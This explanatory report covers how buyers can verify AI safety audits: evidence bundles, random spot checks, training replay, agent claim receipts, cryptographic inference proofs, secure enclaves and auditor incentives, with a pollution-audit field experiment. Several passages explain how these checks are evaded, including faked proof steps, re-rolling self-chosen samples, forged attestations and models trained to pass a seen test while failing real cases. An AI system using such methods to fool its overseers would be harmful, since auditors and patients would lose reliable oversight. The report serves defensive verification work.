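A bundle can leave some things private. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) comes with the task prompts, tests, reference solutions and a replay script, so readers can recompute every result on the held-out tests (those kept back for the final check). The bundle omits the search code and the prompts to models, because readers don't need them to check those results. The hospital's auditor could similarly publish the chatbot's answers without publishing the chatbot. Publishing the prompts spoils them for future tests, so *LLM Olympiad* (2026) recommends releasing the tasks and scoring scripts after the results. An auditor who must keep them secret permanently needs another method.

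### Choosing items at random

The hospital can run a scoring program on all 1,000 answers in seconds, so it has no reason to check only some of them. Sampling is useful when a person has to read the answers. A pharmacist who needs two minutes for each answer would take more than 33 hours to read them all, but less than seven hours to read a sample of 200.

The hospital should choose the 200 answers only after the auditor has committed to the answers and marks. An auditor who knew the choice in advance could mark those answers carefully and the rest generously. Choosing them by public random draw also protects the auditor, because the hospital cannot pick only the most doubtful answers. Election officials already use random draws to choose which paper ballots to check. In Orange County, California, members of the public and others roll ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit number, according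 to the county's *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*. A published program turns that number into a list of ballots, and any observer can reproduce the list.

Suppose the bundle has N answers, the auditor has falsely marked m of them as passes, and the hospital checks k at random. C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from N. C(N−m, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers that include no false mark. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

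P = 1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k)

Suppose ten of the hospital's 1,000 answers are failures that the auditor marked as refusals, so that the true refusal rate is 97%. A sample of 200 misses the first false mark with probability 800/1,000, then misses the second with probability 799/999, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.11, so the pharmacist has about an 89% chance of finding at least one false mark. She would need to read 258 answers to raise this to 95%.

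If only one mark is false, she has a 20% chance of finding it in 200 answers and would have to read 950 to reach 95%. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a padded score but will probably miss a single dangerous answer. If ten hospitals each drew and checked their own 200 answers, the chance of at least one finding the false mark would rise to about 89%, but each hospital may leave the checking to the others.

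The formula assumes that the pharmacist recognises every false mark she reads. It gives the chance of finding a problem but not the problem's size, so if she finds one false mark, the hospital should read the remaining answers.

A spot check can also discourage cheating. *ReplayAudit* includes a simple model of a cheat who keeps a gain if undetected and pays a penalty if caught. Cheating loses money on average when the penalty is more than (1−P)/P times the gain, where P is the chance of detection. With an 89% chance of detection, a penalty of about 12% of the gain would be enough, but with a 20% chance it would have to be more than four times the gain. The model assumes that somebody collects the penalty, which buyers cannot yet count on.

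### Settling disputes

Suppose the pharmacist decides that answer 417 is a failure. The hospital publishes the answer's number, its own mark and its reason, and the auditor replies. A computer can settle some disputes, such as whether a file matches its hash or whether the scoring code gives 980. Others need judgement. If the chatbot tells a patient to see a doctor but adds that most people take two tablets, the hospital and the auditor have to apply the committed definition of a refusal, and they may read it differently.

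*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of submitted evaluations, covering every submitting organisation at least once per cycle. The evaluator would flag any new result that fell outside the original report's margin of error. A designated governing body would then settle any remaining disagreement from the recorded evidence and log the outcome. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a shared testing platform where the people who write and review tests pay a deposit that they can lose for misconduct.

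Even a carefully written rule can be ambiguous. Zhu and Chang gave their finished rules to a language model and asked it to predict the checking software's verdict in 11 cases, and it was right in three. They had changed the procedure after a first attempt failed, and they tried only one model, so this is weak evidence about how people would read the rules. But an auditor could easily run a similar trial with a few outsiders before committing to a definition of refusal.

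The rules must also cover missing evidence. Zhu and Chang's software marks a result inconclusive when a record is missing, while *ReplayAudit* rejects the work of a company that cannot produce the records a checker requests. The stricter rule suits a paid auditor better, because otherwise the auditor could discard the record of an awkward answer without penalty. Buyers who use replay therefore still need someone to settle disputes, but that person can work from a public file and rule on one answer at a time.

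### Replaying purchased fine-tuning

*ReplayAudit* applies this procedure to fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on a customer's data. The customer supplies the data and instructions and receives a finished model, but cannot easily tell whether the company used different settings or skipped part of the training to save money.

Training updates the model in small steps. After every step, the company commits to a record that includes the loss (a measure of the model's error) and the size of the update. It also regularly saves a checkpoint, which holds everything needed to resume training from that point. Once training ends, the company seals the whole series of records. The checker waits until then to pick steps at random. For each one, the checker loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training from there and compares the results with the sealed records.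 The two must match bit for bit.

In the main demonstration, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for 100 steps, saving a checkpoint every five steps. They planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The checker drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and stopped at step 35, where the company's record showed an update of zero and the replay produced about 0.085. The check took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. The random draw had missed step 19, and the checker stopped before reaching step 51, but separate checks of those two steps found both faults.

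The system also tries to improve on purely random choice by ranking the steps by how unusual their records look and taking most of its sample from the top 15%. The researchers tested this on a smaller model trained for 100 steps. When five steps had the wrong learning rate (which controls the size of the updates), a checker needed 37 purely random steps to have at least a 90% chance of selecting one of them, but only 12 guided steps, and the guided audit took about half as long. For five skipped updates, the guided method needed 46 steps and took 38% longer, because none of the skipped updates looked unusual. The researchers chose these sample sizes using their knowledge of the altered steps, which a real customer would not have. The company also writes the records that guide the search, so it could make its false records look ordinary.

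Exact replay requires the company to train in a special mode that removes the usual variation between runs, and the checker needs matching chips and software. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the system added 13% to 50% to the training time, depending on the length of the texts. The checker also sees training data, checkpoints and all the reported measurements. This is easier to accept in fine-tuning than elsewhere, because the customer supplied the data and will receive the model. A developer who sold the hospital access to a chatbot would be much less willing to hand over the chatbot's inner workings.

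A successful audit shows that the replayed steps match the sealed records, but it does not check the other steps or the quality of the finished model. The released package omits the large model files, so outsiders cannot re-run every audit and must trust part of the evidence for a replay system.

### Receipts for an agent's claims

*Actions with Receipts* deals with AI agents that look things up before they answer. Suppose the hospital's chatbot states a maximum dose and cites a drug guide, and the developer keeps a log of what the chatbot read. The citation and the log could both be genuine but not match, because the citation came from another answer or the log shows an older edition of the guide.

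The system issues a receipt for each claim. The receipt records the claim's exact words and where they appear in the answer, the passage cited, the version of the source, and a hash of everything the agent did up to that answer. A final hash covers all these parts, so moving any of them to a different receipt causes a mismatch. A checker can replay the saved receipt and log in about 1.3 milliseconds, whereas running the agent again takes almost 17 seconds.

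The researchers made 1,280 attempts to swap parts between claims, sources and runs, and the system caught 1,275 of them. When they moved a claim to a different place, a citation with a separate log exposed the swap only 18% of the time, compared with 99% for the full receipt. When they switched off one protection at a time, the system caught only 2% to 6% of the swaps that protection was meant to stop. These results are strong evidence that a bundle has to link its parts together as well as include them.

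The receipts depend on an honest recorder, because they preserve a false log just as well as a true one. A valid receipt also doesn't mean that the source supports the claim. The researchers wrote 16 misleading claims that reused words from the cited passages to pass a simple word-matching test, and all 16 passed. In a larger set of claims that people had judged, word matching accepted 32% of the unsupported ones, and a test that also compared details such as numbers and names accepted about 7%.

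Receipts can also contain passages from the sources, and the logs show what the agent's tools returned. In a hospital this could include patients' details, so the hospital could not simply publish the file. The paper recommends storing only what a check requires, restricting access and setting a date for deletion. Its released package includes the checking code and one complete example that a reader can run, with two events in the agent's log. The package does not include the full data for the paper's main test of 128 records.

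## The case for cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware

Developers and auditors often have good reasons to keep private the material a buyer would need to re-run an audit. A company that sells access to a chatbot will rarely release its weights (the numbers that make up the model), because anyone who had them could run the chatbot without paying. Published test prompts can end up in a developer's training data, even by accident. Some prompts, such as expert questions about biological weapons, are too dangerous to publish.

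Supporters of cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware accept these limits, but offer the hospital a way to verify a test it could never run. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call both technologies "trusted computers". Each can issue a certificate that a particular output came from running a particular program on a particular input. The certificate's reliability depends on mathematics for a proof and on the chip for sealed hardware.

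### Checking work without repeating it

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak computer can check the work of a powerful, untrusted one. In an interactive proof, the checker asks random questions of the prover, the party that did the work. An honest prover can answer all of them, but a prover with a wrong result will almost certainly fail at least one.

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple check of this kind in 1977. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the prover reports that W times X equals Y, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes n³ small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of n numbers, r, and test whether

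W(Xr) = Yr

This check takes only 3n² multiplications, which for n = 4,096 is about 50 million instead of 69 billion. If the checker draws each number in r from p equally likely values, a Y with even one wrong entry will pass with probability at most 1/p. But the checker needs the matrices, and *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that a commitment to secret weights is not enough for this test.

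In refereed delegation, the client gives the same computation to several provers and needs only one of them to be honest. If they all return the same answer, it must be right. If two disagree, a referee compares their records at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a computation with a million steps, about 20 comparisons find the step where the records first differ. The referee re-runs only that step to learn which prover was wrong.

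Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed efficient protocols of this kind in the early 2010s. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of competing provers to Uriel Feige and colleagues, and reports that one of the Canetti, Riva and Rothblum protocols is in commercial use. *Verde* (2025) adapts the method to machine learning. With this method, a single honest party wins even if most of the parties lie, whereas a majority vote would fail. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a version in which the honest party also uses far fewer resources than its opponents, however many there are.

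All the competing parties need a copy of the model, which is a problem when a company keeps its model secret. The hospital's developer could give the model to two rival auditors under a duty of confidentiality. The hospital would then only need to trust that at least one was honest, which is easier than trusting a single auditor the developer chose. The two auditors' computers would also have to produce identical results at every step, which ordinary AI software does not guarantee.

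A succinct proof works with a single prover. In a typical design, described in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to its weights and then runs the model on the test. Starting with the last layer, it uses random challenge numbers to reduce a claim about each layer's output to a claim about that layer's weights and input. The input is the previous layer's output, so the process continues back to the prompts, which the checker can look up. At each layer the checker compares a few values with the commitments and never needs the full set of weights. Random masking keeps those few values from revealing anything about the model.

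The prover can derive the challenge numbers by hashing everything it has already committed to, so nobody else has to supply them. The proof is then a file that the hospital, an insurer or a journalist can check.

### Proving a test score

In *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (2024), Tobin South and colleagues proposed using succinct proofs for evaluations. A developer would run a committed model on a benchmark and publish the score with a proof that this model achieved it.

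Suppakit Waiwitlikhit, Daniel Kang and colleagues went further the same year with ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its training data as well as its weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. The developer can then answer an auditor's questions about either, such as whether the data include a certain copyrighted work, and attach a proof to each answer. Proving the training was slow even for small models. Liang and colleagues quote a figure of 328 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 3.5 million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and train for many thousands of steps.

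Liang and colleagues prove only how the finished model performs, so the computation needed for the proof no longer depends on how long the developer trained the model. The auditor chooses the measure, which could be the model's average error on medical text, the gap between its results for two groups of people, or the probability it gives to refusals of dangerous requests.

A proof of the hospital's 98% would also have to cover how the chatbot chose each word and how the auditor marked the answers, because the figure comes from counting refusals in written answers, not from the model's probability of refusing. A fixed scoring program would add fairly little to the proof, but if another language model did the marking, the proof would have to cover that model's run too.

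### What proofs cost in 2026

The table compares four systems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) provides the figures for zkLLM. Liang and colleagues and Lim and Yong provide the figures for their own systems. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) provides those for a system that the AI company Anthropic released in November. A token is a word or part of a word.

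| System | Parameters | Time to make the proof | Hides the weights? | Share of the computation proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Yes | All |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Yes, by design | The main operations, timed separately on artificial data and added up |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds for at most 8 tokens | No | 5 of 163 parts |
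| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1 second for 110 tokens | Yes | All |

Proving time has fallen quickly. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, published in April 2026, Bicakci judged proofs computationally impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. Seven months later, FlashProve produced a proof for a model several times larger. To adjust for model size, *Sable* (2026), which describes another proof system, divides proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters in use. On that measure, zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second and FlashProve takes 0.56, about 54 times less, although FlashProve ran on a newer chip.

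If each of the auditor's 1,000 prompts and its answer total 500 tokens, FlashProve would take about 76 minutes to prove all half a million tokens on a single H100 (an Nvidia AI chip). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts published proving times for other systems at roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, so they would take between three hours and five days for the same test. The hospital would have little work to do, because checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds in most of these systems.

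Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. A developer would struggle to handle this overhead on every answer it gave to patients, but an audit needs each proof only once. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) is mainly about the harder task of letting customers check that each reply came from the promised model. Anthropic sells models and would be a prover under such a scheme, but it released the code, so outsiders can look for mistakes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes a description of the work as "intermediate progress".

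All four systems prove an integer version of the model, which is a more serious limitation than the amount of computation proofs require. Chatbots normally run on floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds at every step, but proofs need far less computation when they use whole numbers. The two versions can give different answers. Lim and Yong compared their integer version of a small model with the original at 334,705 places in a collection of Wikipedia text, and the two chose the same next token about 85% of the time. An earlier integer version produced gibberish because it kept too few digits in one part of the model, and a proof of that output could still have been valid.

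Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such proofs cover an integer version of the model, not the floating-point version customers use. An honest developer may be unable to prove an answer that the customer's model really gave, because the integer version would have given a different one. For an audit, the developer could sell the integer version that the auditor tested, or the auditor could run both versions and show that they refuse equally often. The second option again requires some trust in the auditor, since no proof covers the floating-point run.

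Song, an independent researcher, proposes proving the floating-point computation directly. The developer's software records the model's intermediate results while it runs as usual, then proves that only a random sample of the steps is correct to within a small rounding error. The largest complete model Song reports proving with the newest method has 4 billion parameters, so the approach is far behind FlashProve in scale. That proof was also done in a development setting with few samples.

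### Proving only a sample

Lim and Yong use sampling to extend proofs to a model with 70 billion parameters. They divide its computation into 163 parts, roughly two for each layer. The developer commits to the numbers that pass between the parts before a random draw chooses which parts to prove. The first and last parts are always included because they tie the proof to the prompt and the answer. In their run, the draw chose three more. The proof was about 4 megabytes, and checking it took 46 seconds and did not require the weights.

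Proving only a sample of a model's parts saves time. On a smaller model with 47 parts, proving seven took 22% as long as proving them all. But the formula for spot checks of answers applies here too. Choosing three of 161 parts at random gives a 3/161 chance, or about 1.9%, of catching a single false part. It would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to raise this to 95%. Choosing 20 parts would give a 12% chance in one audit.

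Whether this is good enough depends on what the developer might do. A developer who saves money by running a cheaper model would falsify many parts at once, and a small sample would probably expose it. A developer who wants to turn a dangerous answer into a refusal could run most of the model honestly and falsify the numbers at one point, which might leave only one or two false parts. If it did this to ten of the hospital's 1,000 answers, with one false part in each and a separate sample drawn for each answer, the auditor would have about a 17% chance of catching at least one. The chance of detection could add up over the many sections of a long audit, but a single audit at this sampling rate is weak protection against a faked score.

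The developer must also have no control over which parts are sampled for proof. If a hash of the developer's own commitments picks the sample, the developer can change a false number slightly, check the new sample, and repeat until the sample misses that number. In Lim and Yong's experiment on a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. They recommend fixing the commitments first and then picking the sample with a random number from the auditor or a public source, much as election officials roll dice after the ballots are in to choose which ones to check.

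Song sets a threshold for how much of the computation must be falsified before a proof has to catch it, and the default is half. With 105 random checks in each of three groups, a developer who falsifies half or more has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing, even with 2⁶⁴ retries. But a developer who falsifies just under half could pass every time. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 checks instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much work. Song chose the default with limiting that work in mind and states that the system does not reliably catch small changes to the output. An auditor worried about ten bad answers should therefore use a full proof, which FlashProve is now fast enough to make realistic.

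*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster check based on sampling. The developer commits to a complete run in 5.8 milliseconds, and the customer verifies a randomly chosen path through the model in about 12 milliseconds. This requires the developer to reveal the weights along that path. One check reveals very little of the model, but a developer might not accept thousands of them.

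### Running the audit inside an enclave

An enclave avoids most of this overhead because the computer runs the test directly. The chip keeps the enclave's memory encrypted and signs a statement of what it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design and prototype for safety tests in which the developer and the auditor need not trust each other. The prototype is meant to keep the auditor from copying the model and the developer from seeing the test.

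The procedure has three steps:

1. **Preparing the model.** If the model is too large, an enclave makes a smaller version by storing each weight with fewer digits. It publishes a signed statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version. The developer can skip this step if the original fits.
2. **Running the audit.** A fresh enclave starts from public software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing the key and a hash of the software. The developer and the auditor each check this statement, then encrypt the model and the test so that only this enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. A second signed statement ties that result to the hashes of the model, the test questions and the scoring code, and goes into a transparency log.
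3. **Using the model.** The developer serves customers from another enclave, which refuses to start if the model's hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and its audit result.

The hospital would look up the second step's statement in the log, check the chip maker's signature, and compare the software's hash with the published version. It would then know that this model scored 98% on this test, even if it had never heard of the auditor. But it could not read the 1,000 answers, because only the overall result leaves the enclave. So a pharmacist could not find the thirty "refusals" that name a dose, and a stranger could not expose a flaw in the scoring, as one did with Sakana AI's results.

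Somebody with access therefore has to check the test. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the scoring code beforehand. This takes less work than supervising the whole audit, since nobody can secretly change the test or the result afterwards. The enclave could also release a hash of the answer file and keep an encrypted copy, so an accredited auditor could read the answers later if a buyer complained.

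Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. Their enclave ran on an ordinary processor and handled 1.84 tokens per second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. A graphics chip (GPU) without an enclave handled 202 tokens per second at $0.12, so the enclave was about 110 times slower and 48 times as expensive. The paper highlights a 21.7-fold cost difference, but this compares the GPU with an ordinary processor running no enclave, which cost $2.61. The enclave itself slightly more than doubled the cost, and most of the rest of the increase came from not using a GPU.

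Even these costs are low for an audit. Half a million tokens would take a little over three days and cost $29, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic audit would cost at least $300,000. Memory was a tighter constraint, because the model fitted only after the researchers cut its weights to 4 bits each. This lowered its score on the knowledge questions from 58.9% to 51.4%. The compressed model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of the toxicity tests, compared with 2.6% for the more precise version on the GPU. The similar rates are reassuring, but a buyer of the full model would want to know whether the same prompts produced toxic answers in both versions.

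### Enclaves on graphics chips

Newer GPUs have largely removed these limits. Schnabl and colleagues expected that moving to a GPU with enclave support would cut the overhead to about fivefold. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured far less on Nvidia's B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Running the same work on the same machine, they found that turning the protection on slowed a well-configured system by only 1% to 3%, but slowed one with standard software settings by 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so they have an interest in a low figure, but they also published the higher one.

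The remaining delay comes largely from moving data. Calculations inside the GPU run at full speed, but the system has to encrypt data that passes between the GPU and the main processor, and between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same bottleneck on the previous generation of chips. Processing many prompts together can reduce an audit's delay per prompt, because part of the delay is the same for a large batch as for a small one.

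Large models need several GPUs, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as an obstacle. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes how Nvidia's B300 lets an operator join up to eight GPUs into one protected group. An auditor could now test a much larger model without shrinking it first. The GPU also does ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the enclave can run the same version of the model customers use, which most proof systems cannot yet do.

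### Trusting the chip maker

Critics reply that enclaves only shift trust to the company that makes the chip. Song writes that the hospital would have to rely on the maker's secret signing keys, the software built into the chip, and the chip's resistance to leaking information while it works. The method also excludes developers whose AI chips lack suitable protection.

Security researchers have forged attestations from enclaves made by leading chip companies, so a valid signature does not always mean that a genuine enclave ran the test. Physical access to the machine makes attacks easier, and according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's description of the H100's protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This is a problem for audits because the developer may own the machine and also gain from a false result.

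An auditor can reduce the danger by running the test in a data centre that the developer does not control. The signed statement also identifies the versions of the chip's built-in software and the enclave's program, so a buyer can reject versions with known flaws. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on chips from several makers, but concede that this protects the result while weakening secrecy. Suppose three makers' chips each have an independent 10% chance of having been broken. If buyers insist that all three results agree, a forger needs all three chips to be broken, and the chance of that is 0.1%. But a thief needs only one broken chip to steal the model or the test, and the chance that at least one of the three is broken is 27%, compared with 10% for a single chip.

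The protection an audit needs depends on the likely attacker. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI systems while they run, including methods for verifying them, and rated none as adequate against a highly capable state operating the system. Rival powers therefore can't rely on enclaves alone to police a treaty. The hospital, by contrast, faces a company that wants to sell a chatbot. Choosing easy prompts is simple and hard to punish, while forging an attestation would require rare skills and would be plain fraud if discovered, so the chip is unlikely to be the weakest part of that audit.

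Proofs also require some trust. Many proof systems, including the one Lim and Yong use, depend on public numbers that someone must generate from a secret. Anyone who kept the secret could forge proofs. Lim and Yong generated the numbers themselves, which is fine for measuring speed, but a real service would need many parties to generate them together so that no single party knew the secret. The programmers must also translate the model into equations correctly, since a proof shows only that the equations hold. Song had a computer check 696 definitions and theorems about his design, which makes errors in the parts they cover much less likely.

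### When a certified model fails

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that stronger cryptography does not solve. For example, an insurance company might have to prove that its model decides claims accurately, although it would save money by rejecting as many as possible. If the auditor sends the test cases before the company commits to a model, the company can choose one that decides nearly all of those cases correctly but wrongly rejects customers' claims. It can then give a valid zero-knowledge proof of the model's accuracy on the test cases and use exactly that model on its customers.

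The company can do this because it saw the test before committing to the model. It builds training data that teach the model to decide the test cases correctly and reject almost everything else. It then trains the model by the normal method, so even a proof of correct training would not reveal the cheating. In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model scored over 99% on the auditor's test and under 30% on new cases of the same kind. The attack also worked when the company knew only a small part of the test. Comparing the training data with the test data is no defence, because the researchers proved that a cheating company can always pass a standard statistical comparison.

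Luck and colleagues used similar methods to obtain false certificates of fairness and privacy. They then examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some of the six do not specify how the auditor should choose the test, and are vulnerable only if the test uses public data, as the schemes' own examples do. The main demonstrations use decision trees, which are far simpler than chatbots, although other kinds of model were also vulnerable. Luck and colleagues do not show how large the gap could become for a chatbot, but a developer who had the hospital's prompts in advance would have the same opportunity.

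The remedy is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor chooses or reveals the test. Liang and colleagues build this order into their system. Luck and colleagues prove that a certificate also holds for new cases, within a small margin of error, if the test is independent of both the model and its training data. The new cases must still resemble those in the test, so the certificate would not cover patients who write very differently from the auditor.

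Reversing the order protects a test only once. The developer sees the prompts when it runs its model on them to make a proof. It can then train its next model on them, which would inflate the score if an auditor reused the list. Hiding the prompts from buyers behind a commitment would keep dangerous questions from the public, but the developer would still see them. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it reuses a test that the developer has largely learned, and that auditors need a steady supply of fresh data.

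An enclave has a clear advantage here because it also hides the prompts from the developer. The auditor can test this year's chatbot and next year's on the same secret prompts and compare the scores fairly. The auditor should still limit how many models a developer can submit, since one who submitted hundreds of slightly different models would learn something about the test from the scores alone.

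Without an enclave, the auditor has to write a new test each time. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to write a good prompt, 1,000 prompts will take her about 83 hours, while FlashProve takes 76 minutes to prove the answers.

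## Does re-checking remove the auditor's conflict of interest?

A hospital that re-scores the chatbot's answers, or checks a proof that the test ran as reported, still relies on an auditor whom the developer chose and paid. Re-checking doesn't remove the auditor's motive to please the developer. It can only make acting on that motive riskier, and how much riskier depends on what the auditor does.

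### Four ways to favour a client

An auditor can falsify results, choose easy tests, run many tests and report only the best results, or soften the conclusion. The table assumes that the hospital's auditor publishes a full evidence bundle.

| What the auditor does | Example | Does replay expose it? | Does a commitment made before the test expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifies results | Marks answers that name a dose as refusals, or invents answers | Re-scoring exposes false marks; invented answers need a re-run | No |
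| Chooses easy tests | Writes prompts that almost any chatbot would refuse | No | No |
| Reports the best of many tests | Tests five lists of prompts and publishes one result | No | Yes, if the auditor registers every test publicly |
| Softens the conclusion | Calls a 93% refusal rate "robust" | No | Only if the auditor defined "robust" beforehand |

Replay is best at catching false marks, because the checker and the auditor look at the same answers. Invented answers are harder to catch because they pass re-scoring, and a re-run exposes them only if the new result differs by more than the chatbot's ordinary variation. An auditor who invented five good answers out of 1,000 could blame that variation for the difference.

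Re-checking does not remove the conflict of interest, because the auditor can still choose easy prompts, and an easy test gives the same high score every time it is replayed. If the prompts are published, a buyer such as a pharmacist can see that they are easy, but the auditor can disagree, and replaying the test won't settle who is right. Having the auditor commit to the prompts in advance proves only that it chose them before the test. Taking the choice away from the auditor would help more, for example by having buyers write the prompts or by drawing them at random from a large pool that someone else maintains.

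An auditor can report selectively without falsifying any data. Suppose the chatbot refuses 96% of dangerous requests and the auditor wants to report 98%. A single test of 100 prompts will reach 98% or more by luck about 23% of the time. If the auditor runs five such tests, each with fresh prompts, the chance that at least one reaches 98% is about 73%, and with ten tests it is about 93%. The auditor can then publish only the lucky test, and every replay will confirm it. Luck matters less in larger tests. With 1,000 prompts, a single test has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching 98%. But a large test gives no protection if the auditor also tries different hidden instructions or different definitions of a refusal, because the effects of those choices don't average out as prompts are added.

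If the auditor publicly commits to one list of prompts and one attempt per prompt, readers can see when a promised result is missing. But the auditor can privately test five lists, commit to the one that scores highest and run it again, leaving a public record with nothing missing. The developer's server logs would show 6,000 prompts instead of the planned 1,000, but the developer controls the logs and benefits from the high score. A developer can also do the selecting itself, by hiring three auditors under confidentiality agreements and publishing only the most favourable report. The auditor who wrote that report may have done nothing wrong. Only a rule that developers register every audit when they sign the contract would reveal the other two audits.

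Auditors can commit to some conclusions in advance. If the hospital's auditor announces that it will write "inadequate" for any refusal rate below 95%, and then calls 93% "robust", anyone can see that it broke its own rule. Committing in advance is much harder when auditing an organisation, because the auditor has to weigh interviews and internal records that nobody could have foreseen.

### When shading a report pays

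A simple condition describes when an auditor has a financial reason to shade a report. Let G be what the auditor gains by doing so, L what it loses if someone catches and punishes it, and p the probability of that happening. Shading pays when

G > p × L

If an auditor gains 1 by cheating and loses 5 if caught, the chance of detection must exceed 20% to deter it. This assumes the auditor keeps the gain even when caught, unlike the cheat in the *ReplayAudit* model, who loses it. It also assumes the auditor cares only about the average outcome, so a cautious firm might stay honest at a lower chance of detection.

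The probability p is the product of three others: that somebody checks, that the check exposes the fault, and that the auditor suffers a loss once exposed. Suppose there is a 25% chance that any buyer checks the hospital's bundle. A pharmacist who reads 200 answers has about an 89% chance of finding at least one of ten false marks. If an exposed auditor loses its business half the time, p is 0.25 × 0.89 × 0.5, or about 11%, and the auditor still profits from cheating. Even if a check always exposed the fault, p would rise only to 12.5%. To raise it further, more buyers would have to check, or more of the auditors they caught would have to lose business.

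A replay has almost no chance of exposing an auditor's use of easy prompts, so p stays low even if every buyer checks. An auditor who can no longer get away with false marks therefore has a reason to switch to easy prompts. With replay, scores could then be calculated more accurately but remain just as flattering. This is only a prediction from the condition, but it is a reason to distrust a replay scheme that has no rule for who picks the test.

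Changing who pays the auditor lowers the gain, G, instead. If a central body picks the next auditor, an auditor wins little future work by pleasing this developer. With a gain of 0.2 and the same loss of 5, a 4% chance of detection is enough to offset the gain. A lower gain also weakens the motive for all four acts, including the two that replay and commitments mostly miss.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

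The best evidence on both remedies comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must submit an audit every year. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator.

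The old system was already strictly supervised on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could keep the same plant for only three consecutive years, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

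The researchers randomly moved 233 of the 473 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

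Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The false reports clustered just below the limit, where they would attract least attention. Auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% were in that range when remeasured. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

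The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of airborne particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in wastewater and mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. This estimate depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings and falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

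The experiment cannot separate the effect of re-checking from the effect of changing how auditors were paid, because every plant in the new system got both. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. That suggests the pay mattered, but the bonus depended on the repeat measurements, so this is evidence for combining payment with re-checking.

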